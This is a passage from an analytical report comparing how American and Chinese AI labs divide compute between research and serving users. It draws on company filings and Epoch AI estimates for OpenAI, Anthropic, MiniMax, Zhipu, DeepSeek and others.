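| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache, at 1 million tokens | DeepSeek-V3.2 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
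| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | About 25% of the main cache | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The rows have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The savings for Kimi Linear and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply to very long texts and would be much smaller for short conversations.

These methods mainly make finished models cheaper to run. Moonshot also made training more efficient with Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang's talk, Muon doubled what the model learned from a given amount of text, and Moonshot added a fix that kept training stable for a trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek also used Muon for V4. More efficient training helps researchers directly, because they can run more experiments on the same chips.

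### Designing the chip and the model together

Lin's most ambitious suggestion was to design the next generation of models and chips together. Chipmakers normally build for a wide range of software, and model developers adapt to whatever chips they can buy. A joint team could leave out circuits the model never uses and choose a model design that suits the chips China can make. This would matter most if Chinese factories remain unable to match the best foreign ones. Yao traced that limit to lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon.

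Lin said that Alibaba had already missed one chance. Because a new chip takes three years to bring out, its chip team asked him in 2021 whether models would still be Transformers in three years and whether they would still handle images as well as text. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Both answers turned out to be yes. He told the panel that he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder, and recalled that neither side had understood the other's explanations.

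He told the story to show what poverty might yet force people to do, but it fits Yao's diagnosis at least as well. Alibaba had a chip team and a model team in 2021, and the project failed because the teams could not communicate and nobody would commit to a three-year prediction.

DeepSeek has taken a smaller step in this direction. V4 consists of many sub-networks spread across chips that constantly exchange data. DeepSeek wrote software that sends one batch of data while the chips process another. This sped up ordinary use by 1.5 to 1.73 times in tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, though DeepSeek released only the Nvidia version. It also calculated that each gigabyte per second of connection speed is enough to keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and advised chipmakers not to devote silicon to faster connections beyond that ratio.

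Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk. He said DeepSeek bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, and he was cautiously optimistic about training on them. So far, DeepSeek has adapted its software to existing chips and offered advice about future ones, which is less than designing chips and software together. Google, a wealthy company, has designed its own AI chips and trained its models on them for years.

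Designing a chip around a model is also a bet that the model's design will last. Someone who bet in 2021 that nothing fundamental would change would have been right. A chip built closely around today's Transformer would make the current paradigm cheaper, but it might be badly suited to a new one.

### New paradigms or cheaper versions

The attention methods all make a known paradigm more efficient, so none is a new paradigm in the panel's sense. *DeepSeek-V4* uses "new paradigm" for reasoning models, whose answers improve with longer reasoning, and presents its own attention design as a way to remove a bottleneck for them. DeepSeek's model is still a Transformer. Moonshot calls its design a "drop-in replacement" for full attention, meaning that a developer can swap it in without changing the rest of the model.

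*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports even more plainly that there was "no algorithmic innovation" in post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and act as an agent. It attributes the gains there to more and better data. DeepSeek expects further progress from scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together. This would be expensive, although others hold up the company's thrift as an alternative to scale.

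DeepSeek's thrift has produced a model that matches Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 5 on one test but trails it on another. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it solved 74.2% of the tasks and Opus 5 solved 74.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, it scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek says its model still trails the leading closed models on the hardest work.

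Moonshot found ways to save compute but still chose to build a very large model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts its Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, which quickly followed OpenAI's. K3 came close to the best American models on release, and Moonshot did not price it as a cheap substitute.

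Still, a large enough saving can change what researchers are able to try, as it did with the Transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a translation model that was more accurate and faster to train, and it became the basis of everything the panel discussed. Because it came from Google, this precedent supports the link between efficiency and new paradigms but doesn't show that poor labs are likelier to find one. DeepSeek hopes for something similar from million-token contexts that need less compute, which it describes as a foundation for exploring "future paradigms like online learning", in which a model learns while people use it. By Liang's account, DeepSeek has not yet made continual learning work.

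Even without a new paradigm, models that take less compute to run could ease the problem Lin described. In the earlier example, the small lab spends 80 of its 100 units on delivery and the large lab 400 of its 1,000. Suppose all of this goes to running finished models, and both labs adopt, at the same time, a method that halves the compute needed. The small lab's research compute triples, from 20 units to 60, while the large lab's rises by a third, from 600 to 800. The large lab's lead in research compute falls from thirtyfold to about thirteenfold. This works only if customers don't respond by using the models more. If usage doubles, research compute at both labs returns to its original level.

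## How US labs divide their compute

Most estimates of the share of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use for research fall between 60% and 75%. The large lab in the earlier example used 60%, an arbitrary figure at the low end of that range. Research here includes everything from speculative ideas to the final training run of next month's product, so the share spent on exploration is harder to estimate.

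### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and spending in AI, used press reports to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It added training and research together because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them. That gives $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference, which puts research and development at about 74% of the total (71% if inference is rounded up to $2 billion).

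The two-year assumption makes little difference. Counting only the $1 billion would give 69%, and assuming three years would give 77%. A bigger worry is that the figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast. They also seem to leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch thinks that spending may have been less than OpenAI's own inference bill. Even if the two were equal, research would account for 58% of the combined total.

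Epoch also estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. For most of them it started from the number of operations in the run and converted that into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula they used when they extended the exercise to other companies:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

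Epoch estimated that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilisation (the share of peak speed reached in practice) and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 19 million chip-hours and cost about $37 million.

GPT-4.5 cost far more to train. Epoch knew more about the computers than about the number of operations, so it multiplied an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of all the released models together used 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute, or about $480 million. That percentage could be far off, but even if all three inputs for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their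 ranges, its run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute.

### OpenAI in 2025

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified the documents. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion recorded as research and development and $6.05 billion recorded as cost of revenue. If both payments were for compute, research made up 64% of the total.

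The same documents allow a rough check on Epoch's 2024 estimate. They show $7.81 billion in research and development spending and $2.65 billion in cost of revenue for that year, including staff and other expenses. Epoch's figures of $5 billion and $1.8 billion fit within those totals and leave plausible amounts for staff and other expenses.

In September 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) described OpenAI's compute in 2025 as divided "roughly evenly" between research and inference. Epoch based this on "reported figures" but did not list them, so the reason for the disagreement is a matter of inference. Here is what would have to be true for the two to agree:

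- OpenAI's total cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, more than it paid Microsoft under that heading. If all of it was for inference, the research share falls to 59%.
- An even split would then need another $3.1 billion of inference somewhere else in the accounts. Companies can book the cost of serving free users as marketing, and OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. But only $527 million of this went to Microsoft, so most of the missing inference would have to come from other suppliers.
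- OpenAI would also have to have bought hardly any research compute from those other suppliers.

This is possible but assumes a lot. Epoch may have counted chips rather than dollars, or relied on reports that treated free users differently.

The research share could also be higher than 64%. OpenAI has to give Microsoft a share of its revenue, widely reported as 20%, which would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. If the $6.05 billion includes that payment, OpenAI spent only about $3.4 billion of it on inference, and the research share rises to about 75%. The $10.59 billion is also uncertain, since Zitron says only that it "most likely" refers to the cost of training models. So 64% is a reasonable central figure, but it is weak evidence that the share fell from 74% in 2024.

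The dollar amounts are more reliable than the shares. OpenAI's spending on research compute apparently doubled in a year, from about $5 billion to at least $10.6 billion, while the company was serving around a billion people. Serving them may have taken a larger share of total compute spending, but it did not reduce the amount spent on research.

### Anthropic

Using press reports from near the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research, though it calls the estimate "somewhat speculative". Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch counted as research compute. Its revenue was $4.5 billion and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 40%. Direct costs were therefore $2.7 billion, which Epoch counted as inference. Direct costs normally include things other than compute,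 such as customer support, so the true research share could be higher.

Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the document a US company must submit before selling shares to the public, and it lends some support to Epoch's total. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, cites the amended S-1 as reporting $4.38 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch's $6.8 billion for the full year would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That's believable, since Anthropic averaged $1.5 billion a quarter over those nine months and spent about $3.4 billion in the quarter following the last one of 2025. These figures don't show whether Epoch divided the total correctly.

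For 2026, most accounts of Anthropic's S-1 give a single figure for all compute spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. Sacra warns against treating this ratio as a profit margin, because the spending covers more than answering customers' requests.

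Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the S-1 splits the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third, by an estimate, went to serving customers. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a margin of 85%. If that means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, serving cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, which fits Downing's report. The two reports agree only if "margin" has that meaning, and an estimate is weaker evidence than an audited figure. Still, both suggest that research took at least as high a share of Anthropic's compute in early 2026 as in 2025, although sales had grown enormously.

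| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 74% | Partly a forecast |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6bn | $6.0bn | 64% | Payments to Microsoft only |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | Inference inferred from a margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9bn | Less than a third | Over half | Rests on an estimate |

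OpenAI has not yet published an equivalent filing to check these figures against. It filed confidentially in June 2026, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

Epoch AI has estimated only total compute for Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these totals cover research and inference together. The totals are also very uncertain, so any split between the two would be guesswork. DeepMind's plausible range at the end of 2025 was 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other AI services.

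### When demand runs ahead of the chips

Lin complained about what happens when customers want more than a lab can supply. Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026, but it had the money to address the shortage.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare the company to an airline that leases aircraft and pays for them whether or not the seats are full. If demand is lower than expected, a lab in this position has spare chips that its researchers can use at little extra cost. If demand is higher, the lab has to turn customers away, take chips from its researchers or buy more at short notice.

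Anthropic spent $5 billion on additional short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. OpenAI spent about as much on research compute in all of 2024. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77% from the previous quarter while its revenue rose by 47%, and it went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss. A charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed to the loss.

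It is unclear who used the extra compute. If customers did, Anthropic paid a high price to keep their demand from reducing the compute available for research. If researchers did, research was expanding faster than Anthropic had planned for. Either way, Anthropic could buy enough compute to relieve its shortage, which Tencent could not do in 2025. But the purchase also makes shares of spending a less reliable measure of shares of compute, since an hour on a chip rented at short notice costs more than the same hour under an old contract. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how many tokens it processes for customers, what each one costs or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. With those numbers, one could estimate how Anthropic divides its compute, and not only its spending.

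### How much of the research is exploration

Denain and Wu call all the work before a final run "exploration", but only some of it is exploration as Lin and Yao use the word.

Before a lab commits hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run, it runs scaling experiments, training several small versions of the model to check that performance improves with size as predicted. These experiments test whether an idea works at all when the design is new, but they are closer to quality control when the lab has only changed the mix of training data. Generating synthetic data is usually routine development too. An existing model writes practice problems or worked solutions for the next one, which can take a lot of compute even though nobody doubts that the method works. Unreleased models are the hardest to classify, since a company may drop a model because a bold idea failed or because a rival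 released something better first.

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs, which was 66% of all its compute. Exploration could therefore have made up at most 66% of the total. If a tenth of this research compute went to exploration, the share was about 7%, and if half did, it was about 33%. The published figures don't support either estimate over the other.

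Denain and Wu found that final runs were also a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that mostly follow others, so a low share for final runs doesn't show that US labs are bolder. Spending figures also overstate how much experimenting labs do. Chips sit idle between small experiments and when jobs fail or people look for bugs, so a dollar spent on experiments often buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

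However, OpenAI's last big discovery added little to the cost of final runs. Epoch assumed that turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model such as o1 took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the original model. Using the $37 million example for GPT-4o, that is about $400,000 to $11 million. Most of what OpenAI spent learning how to do this must be in the other $4.5 billion, so at least some of that money paid for a method that nobody had shown to work at that scale before.

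Anthropic's current plans are harder to classify. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. He adds that Anthropic itself says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan resembles the autonomous learning that Yao and others considered a candidate for the next paradigm, and it could fail. But a lab can pursue it largely by making today's models better at writing code and running experiments, which it would also do to please its customers. Anthropic expects its rivals to pursue the same goal, so the bet is not unusual.

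Anthropic has taken on a lot of financial risk. Sacra counts about $895 billion in commitments to buy or lease compute over the coming decades, with $69.8 billion due within a year. But financial risk is different from research risk, because a company can stake its survival on compute and still use all of it for proven methods.

### Signs that OpenAI has narrowed its research

Yao said that commercial work had somewhat weakened OpenAI's taste for innovation, and some evidence supports this. According to 财联社, Sam Altman asked all staff in 2025 to focus on improving the company's chatbot. Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved several very expensive side projects, including its video generator, Sora.

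Sora was both a product and a research project. It had many users, and making video takes a lot of inference compute, so dropping it may have freed chips for research. Its basic method was also well established by the time OpenAI dropped it. But when OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it presented video models as a path towards simulating the physical world, which was a different scientific bet from training chatbots on text. If Tang was right to count multimodality among the candidates for the next paradigm, OpenAI may also have given up a line of exploratory research when it dropped Sora.

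Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI is more direct evidence. Tworek had helped lead the company's work on reasoning models, the kind of discovery at issue here. When he left in January 2026, he said he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI. His complaint resembles Tang's wish that Lin could have more time away from delivery. A person who leaves to start a company has reasons to describe the old employer as unadventurous, and "hard to do" could mean that managers preferred other projects, not that compute was lacking. But OpenAI would then have the same problem Yao saw in Chinese labs, even though he thought it was the American company most likely to find the next paradigm.

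### Start-ups with other ideas

Researchers who leave the big American labs can often find investors, and some have raised large sums for work with no near-term product. The best known is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company had raised about $3 billion by November 2025. That month, Sutskever made an argument similar to Lin's in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the big labs use much of their compute for inference and much of their research effort for product features, so their lead over his company in compute for real research is smaller than it looks.

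The OpenAI figures support Sutskever only if OpenAI spends a small share of its research compute on exploration. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion has to last several years and also pay salaries. If it spends $1 billion a year on compute, which is a generous estimate, that is less than a tenth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research compute in 2025. The two companies would spend about the same on exploration if OpenAI used just under 10% of its research compute for it. Sutskever worked at OpenAI until 2024 and may have a good idea of the real percentage, but he also has a company to promote.

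Others have raised less. Liquid AI, a Massachusetts company that designs alternatives to the Transformer, raised $250 million in December 2024. The Information reported in early 2026 that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for Core Automation, a start-up that works on continual learning. Core Automation may not get the money, and a start-up that begins with an unusual idea may turn to a safer one when its investors want revenue.

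These sums are small compared with the budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, but large for research that may fail. They also fit Lin's remark about the wealthy Americans who backed early electric cars. American researchers whose employers have become too cautious can pursue their ideas elsewhere, so counting only how the large labs use their own chips leaves out some of the exploratory research in the United States.

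Lin was right that American labs put a huge amount of compute into research, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures don't show that a large share of it goes to exploration, and events at OpenAI since 2025 suggest that its share may be falling. But even a small share would be a lot of compute. One twentieth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research compute in 2025 is about $530 million, while MiniMax and Zhipu together spent about $357 million in a year on all research compute, by Denain and Wu's figures.

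## How Chinese companies divide their compute

Two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had to disclose their compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had spent most of it on research, the opposite of what Lin described. But both are small, and neither has a cloud business like Alibaba's. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have many more chips and disclose much less about how they use them.

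### What MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed

Epoch AI took compute spending figures for MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from the companies' listing documents. MiniMax makes language, video and speech models and runs two companion-chat apps, Talkie and Xingye. It spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, so research took 79%. Zhipu spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, so research took 95%. If delivery means running models for users, the claim that Chinese labs spend most of their compute on delivery was false for these two companies in those periods.

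The figure for MiniMax's research share is fairly reliable. MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of its draft prospectus, lists both amounts as payments for cloud services. Even if MiniMax had recorded the cost of serving free users as marketing, and that cost had used up its entire $36 million promotion budget for those nine months, research would still have made up 66% of the total.

Zhipu's 95% is less impressive than it looks. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from models installed on customers' own computers. Those customers supplied the chips for inference, so Zhipu could do plenty of delivery work with few of its own chips, and the cost of that inference does not appear in its accounts.

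Denain and Wu point out that the $183 million also covers only computing services that Zhipu bought from outside suppliers. Zhipu, then registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology, explained in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that it had mainly leased computing equipment in 2024 and switched to buying services in 2025. Its balance sheet suggests that its property and equipment lost about 285 million yuan in value during 2025. If half of that loss occurred in the first six months, and that half was entirely a cost of serving customers, Zhipu's research share falls to 86%.

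### How much went to final training runs

In a study published in March 2026, Denain and Wu estimated how much of this research compute went to the final training runs of released models. A company pays for experiments months before it releases the resulting model, so they compared a year of each company's spending with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Zhipu, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released between October 2024 and September 2025.

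They estimated that final runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Combining these figures with the research shares gives an upper limit on exploration:

| Company | Research share of compute | Final runs' share of research compute | Most that exploration could have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 79% | 22.6% | 61% of all compute |
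| Zhipu | 95% | 12.3% | 84% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | 66% |

The periods don't match exactly, and an upper limit doesn't show how much exploration took place. OpenAI's limit is slightly higher than MiniMax's and well below Zhipu's, so there is no consistent difference in these figures between the American company and the two Chinese ones. But OpenAI had far more compute to explore with, spending about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs, roughly 24 times as much as Zhipu.

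The estimates for final runs are rough. Denain and Wu repeated their calculation 50,000 times, varying the price of a chip-hour, the chips' utilisation and, where a company had disclosed too little, the number of operations in a run. Each time, they used the same price and utilisation for every model, so a wrong assumption about either would push all the estimates in the same direction.

MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 adds the most uncertainty. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs at MiniMax falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. But the range is wide enough that MiniMax may not differ from Zhipu or OpenAI.

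The study also contains two inconsistencies. In the main text, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, but in the appendix they give 1% to 10%. The lower range would make that part of training about three times as expensive. They also put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million, which matches its spending in calendar year 2024, but its prospectus gives about $180 million for the twelve months they describe. They probably used the larger figure in the calculation, because Hailuo 02 would account for 44% of MiniMax's final runs with that figure, close to the "about 40%" they report, and 56% with the smaller one. MiniMax and Zhipu together therefore spent nearly $400 million on research compute in a year, not the $357 million that Denain and Wu's figures add up to.

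### Whether followers experiment less

A company that follows others can skip many experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' outputs or learning from a product launch that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Zhipu doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but this is weak evidence that Zhipu learned from Claude too, because the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the ranges are so wide.

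Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying can't remove the cost of experiments, because MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. That seems right, but a follower's experiments may be attempts to reproduce something a rival has already done, so high spending on experiments doesn't show that a company is trying new ideas.

### What happened when demand grew

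Zhipu's cloud business, which sells access to its models over the internet, grew from 15% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% in the first half of 2026. Far more customers paid for this access, mostly for coding, while revenue from models installed on customers' own machines fell by a fifth. The cost of providing the cloud service rose about 21-fold, from 29 million yuan to 622 million. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that daily use of its main text models in February 2026 was more than six times the December 2025 level.

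Neither company separates compute from salaries and other costs in its latest results, so the next table compares all research and development expenses with the total cost of sales. The figures come from the annual results and the 2026 interim results, including MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | MiniMax: research as a share of research plus cost of sales | Zhipu: the same |
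|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88% | 94% |
| First half of 2025 | 82% | 94% |
| Second half of 2025 | 80% | 83% |
| First half of 2026 | 76% | 75% |

Research spending includes more salaries than customer service spending does, so research's share of compute alone is probably lower than its share of spending. A cautious estimate subtracts every employee's pay from the research budget, as if the whole staff were researchers. That leaves about $228 million at MiniMax and 1.65 billion yuan at Zhipu for the first half of 2026, or 70% of the total at each company. Zhipu also reported that its cloud revenue per yuan of compute had risen about 14-fold. Since that revenue rose 28-fold, its compute spending must have roughly doubled, which would put the research share nearer 75%.

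Rising demand has clearly increased the share of compute used for delivery. MiniMax's accounts for earlier years, which list compute separately, show research's share falling from 92% in 2023 to 84% in 2024 and 79% in the first nine months of 2025. A research share of 70% to 75% is still a large majority, and it is at the upper end of the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Research and development spending also grew despite the shift, rising by 139% at MiniMax and 34% at Zhipu between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

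Zhipu's increased spending may have bought little extra compute. Zhipu said that demand for compute had exceeded supply since February 2026, and cloud providers were raising their prices at the time. If a chip-hour cost a third more than a year earlier, Zhipu's researchers had about as many chip-hours as before.

Zhipu now uses a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips for inference. The chips' limited memory made very long texts difficult to handle, but Zhipu's engineers tripled the cluster's performance with software written for it. If these chips are less useful for training, serving customers on them takes little compute away from researchers. In the earlier example of a small lab with 100 units of compute, any chip could be used for training or inference. MiniMax is closer to that example because it moves its rented capacity between the two as needed.

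Money is unlikely to be the main limit on research at Zhipu or MiniMax for a while. In July 2026 Zhipu sold new shares for about 27 billion yuan, nearly 13 times what it had spent on research and development in the previous six months. MiniMax raised about $2 billion the same month by selling shares and bonds. Investors will expect revenue, so the money could pay for either research or delivering products.

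### Research spending on products

The filings contradict Lin's claim if "delivery" means only inference. He more likely also meant training the models that customers and product teams ask for, and the filings weaken that claim much less.

MiniMax counts all training, fine-tuning and experimentation as research and development, including its work on M2-her, a model it built for its companion-chat apps. Lin's team would have classed a request for such a model as delivery. MiniMax attributes the growth in its research spending mainly to more frequent "model iteration and upgrades", which sounds more like routine development than a search for a new paradigm.

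Zhipu says it works best when "research problems originate from real tasks" and the results go straight into the next model. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu spent a month giving it more reinforcement learning on long tasks. In Zhipu's own coding tests, it completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2. Zhipu presents this as evidence that this kind of training can still improve models a lot. That is probably true, but the method was already known to work.

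Some of Zhipu's other research is more adventurous. It has run only early experiments with a "loop transformer", which passes its calculations through the same layers several times so that it can reason in more steps without more parameters. Zhipu also wants each model to help train the next one, which resembles the autonomous learning discussed at AGI-Next. AI agents already turn real jobs into training exercises, check that they can be solved, and look for ways a model could cheat on them, but Zhipu says people still do a considerable part of this work. The company's accounts combine these projects with the routine ones.

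Lin is right about these companies in 2025 if delivery in the broad sense, which covers inference, final training runs and product work within research, took more than half of their compute. At MiniMax, inference and final training runs took about 39%, so slightly less than a fifth of the remaining research would have to be product work. At Zhipu, the share would have to be about two fifths.

Lin, however, said "the vast majority". If that means 80%, product work would have to make up two thirds of the remaining research at MiniMax and three quarters at Zhipu. Both are possible, but applying the same broad definition of delivery to OpenAI and Anthropic would also reclassify much of their research as delivery and shrink the contrast between the two countries.

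### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Lin's description is most convincing for Alibaba, where he worked and where his colleagues made the same complaint to management. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also told analysts in November 2025 that the company couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with cloud customers' orders.

Alibaba later said that more than 60% of the capacity of its self-designed chips served outside customers. That left less than 40% for its shopping sites, the Qwen app and research combined. If Alibaba divides all its chips this way, research gets less than 40% of its compute. But Alibaba may reserve a larger share of its Nvidia chips for training, in which case research gets more of the total than these figures suggest.

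Tencent puts its own needs ahead of those of cloud customers, but its products come before research. On an earnings call in May 2025, its president, Martin Lau, said that AI chips would go first to uses that bring immediate returns, such as advertising and content recommendations, and next to training large language models. This is similar to Lin's complaint, except that advertising takes priority instead of cloud customers. But Lau also said on the call that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. If he was right, its researchers had enough chips for the training they had planned, though not necessarily for other experiments.

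ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts. It does publicise its Doubao models' usage, and in December 2025 it said they processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day.

A token count can be converted into a rough number of chips. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Suppose that Doubao uses 18 billion parameters at a time, as Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash does, and that the chips run at 20% of their peak speed. Then:

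$$\frac{50\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}\times 2\times 18\times10^{9}}{10^{15}\times 0.2\times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}\approx 104{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

The number could be less than half of this, because a model can store the results for text it has already read and reuse them instead of computing them again. It could also be higher if Doubao's models are larger. MiniMax's entire compute bill for the first nine months of 2025 would pay for renting about 14,000 chips at $2 an hour. ByteDance probably uses several times as much compute to answer users as MiniMax uses for everything. But ByteDance also has a large research programme, so this doesn't show that answering users takes most of its compute.

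### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on its compute use in early 2025, just after its R1 model made it famous. Over one 24-hour period, it used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips to run its V3 and R1 models for users. When traffic fell at night, it moved some of these chips to research and training.

Inference's share of DeepSeek's compute depends on how many chips the company had, which has to be estimated. If it had the 10,000 A100s that Waves reported in 2024 and the 2,048 H800s used to train V3, its total processing power was equivalent to about 5,200 H800s, and inference took about 35% of that. If Dylan Patel's guess of 50,000 newer chips was closer, inference took about 4%. Under both estimates, most of the compute was available for other work even during a surge of users, which fits Liang's account that DeepSeek treats its products as a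 sideline. These figures are from before V4, and demand may since have grown faster than DeepSeek's supply of chips.

Moonshot has disclosed less. In November 2025, developers asked it about a report that one of its models had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot replied that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to measure because a major part of it was research and experiments. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs are a minority of research compute, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot spends on serving users.

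### When one company's customer is another company's lab

Lin's claim could be true of Alibaba but not of China as a whole, partly because Alibaba's customers include other AI developers. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) describes an agreement for MiniMax to buy cloud services from Alibaba until the end of 2028. All of MiniMax's research compute comes from cloud providers, so some of its experiments may well run on Alibaba's chips. Alibaba's staff would consider that work delivery to a customer, while MiniMax records it as research.

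Suppose that Alibaba has 100 units of compute, gives its own researchers 20 and sells the other 80. If AI developers use a quarter of what it sells to train models, another 20 units support research, for a total of 40. Lin would have been correct that delivery took 80% of his company's compute, but applying that figure to all of China would miss half of the research. AI developers also sell to Alibaba. MiniMax, for example, sells Alibaba's businesses the use of its models.

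MiniMax and Zhipu's spending doesn't show how China as a whole divides its compute. Their combined $400 million a year is tiny beside the budgets of the largest companies. Tencent alone made roughly $11 billion of capital investments in 2025. Even if most Chinese AI developers spend most of their compute on research, most of the country's AI chips could still serve customers, advertisers and app users. The disclosures refute the narrow version of Lin's claim for MiniMax and Zhipu and make it doubtful for DeepSeek, but they can't settle it for the companies that own most of the chips.

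## How large the compute gap between the two countries is

Lin guessed that American compute was 10 to 100 times greater than "ours". Estimates of total national compute around that time suggest a gap of 5 to 14 times, depending on which chips count as Chinese. Some gaps between individual labs are larger and fall within his range.

### National totals

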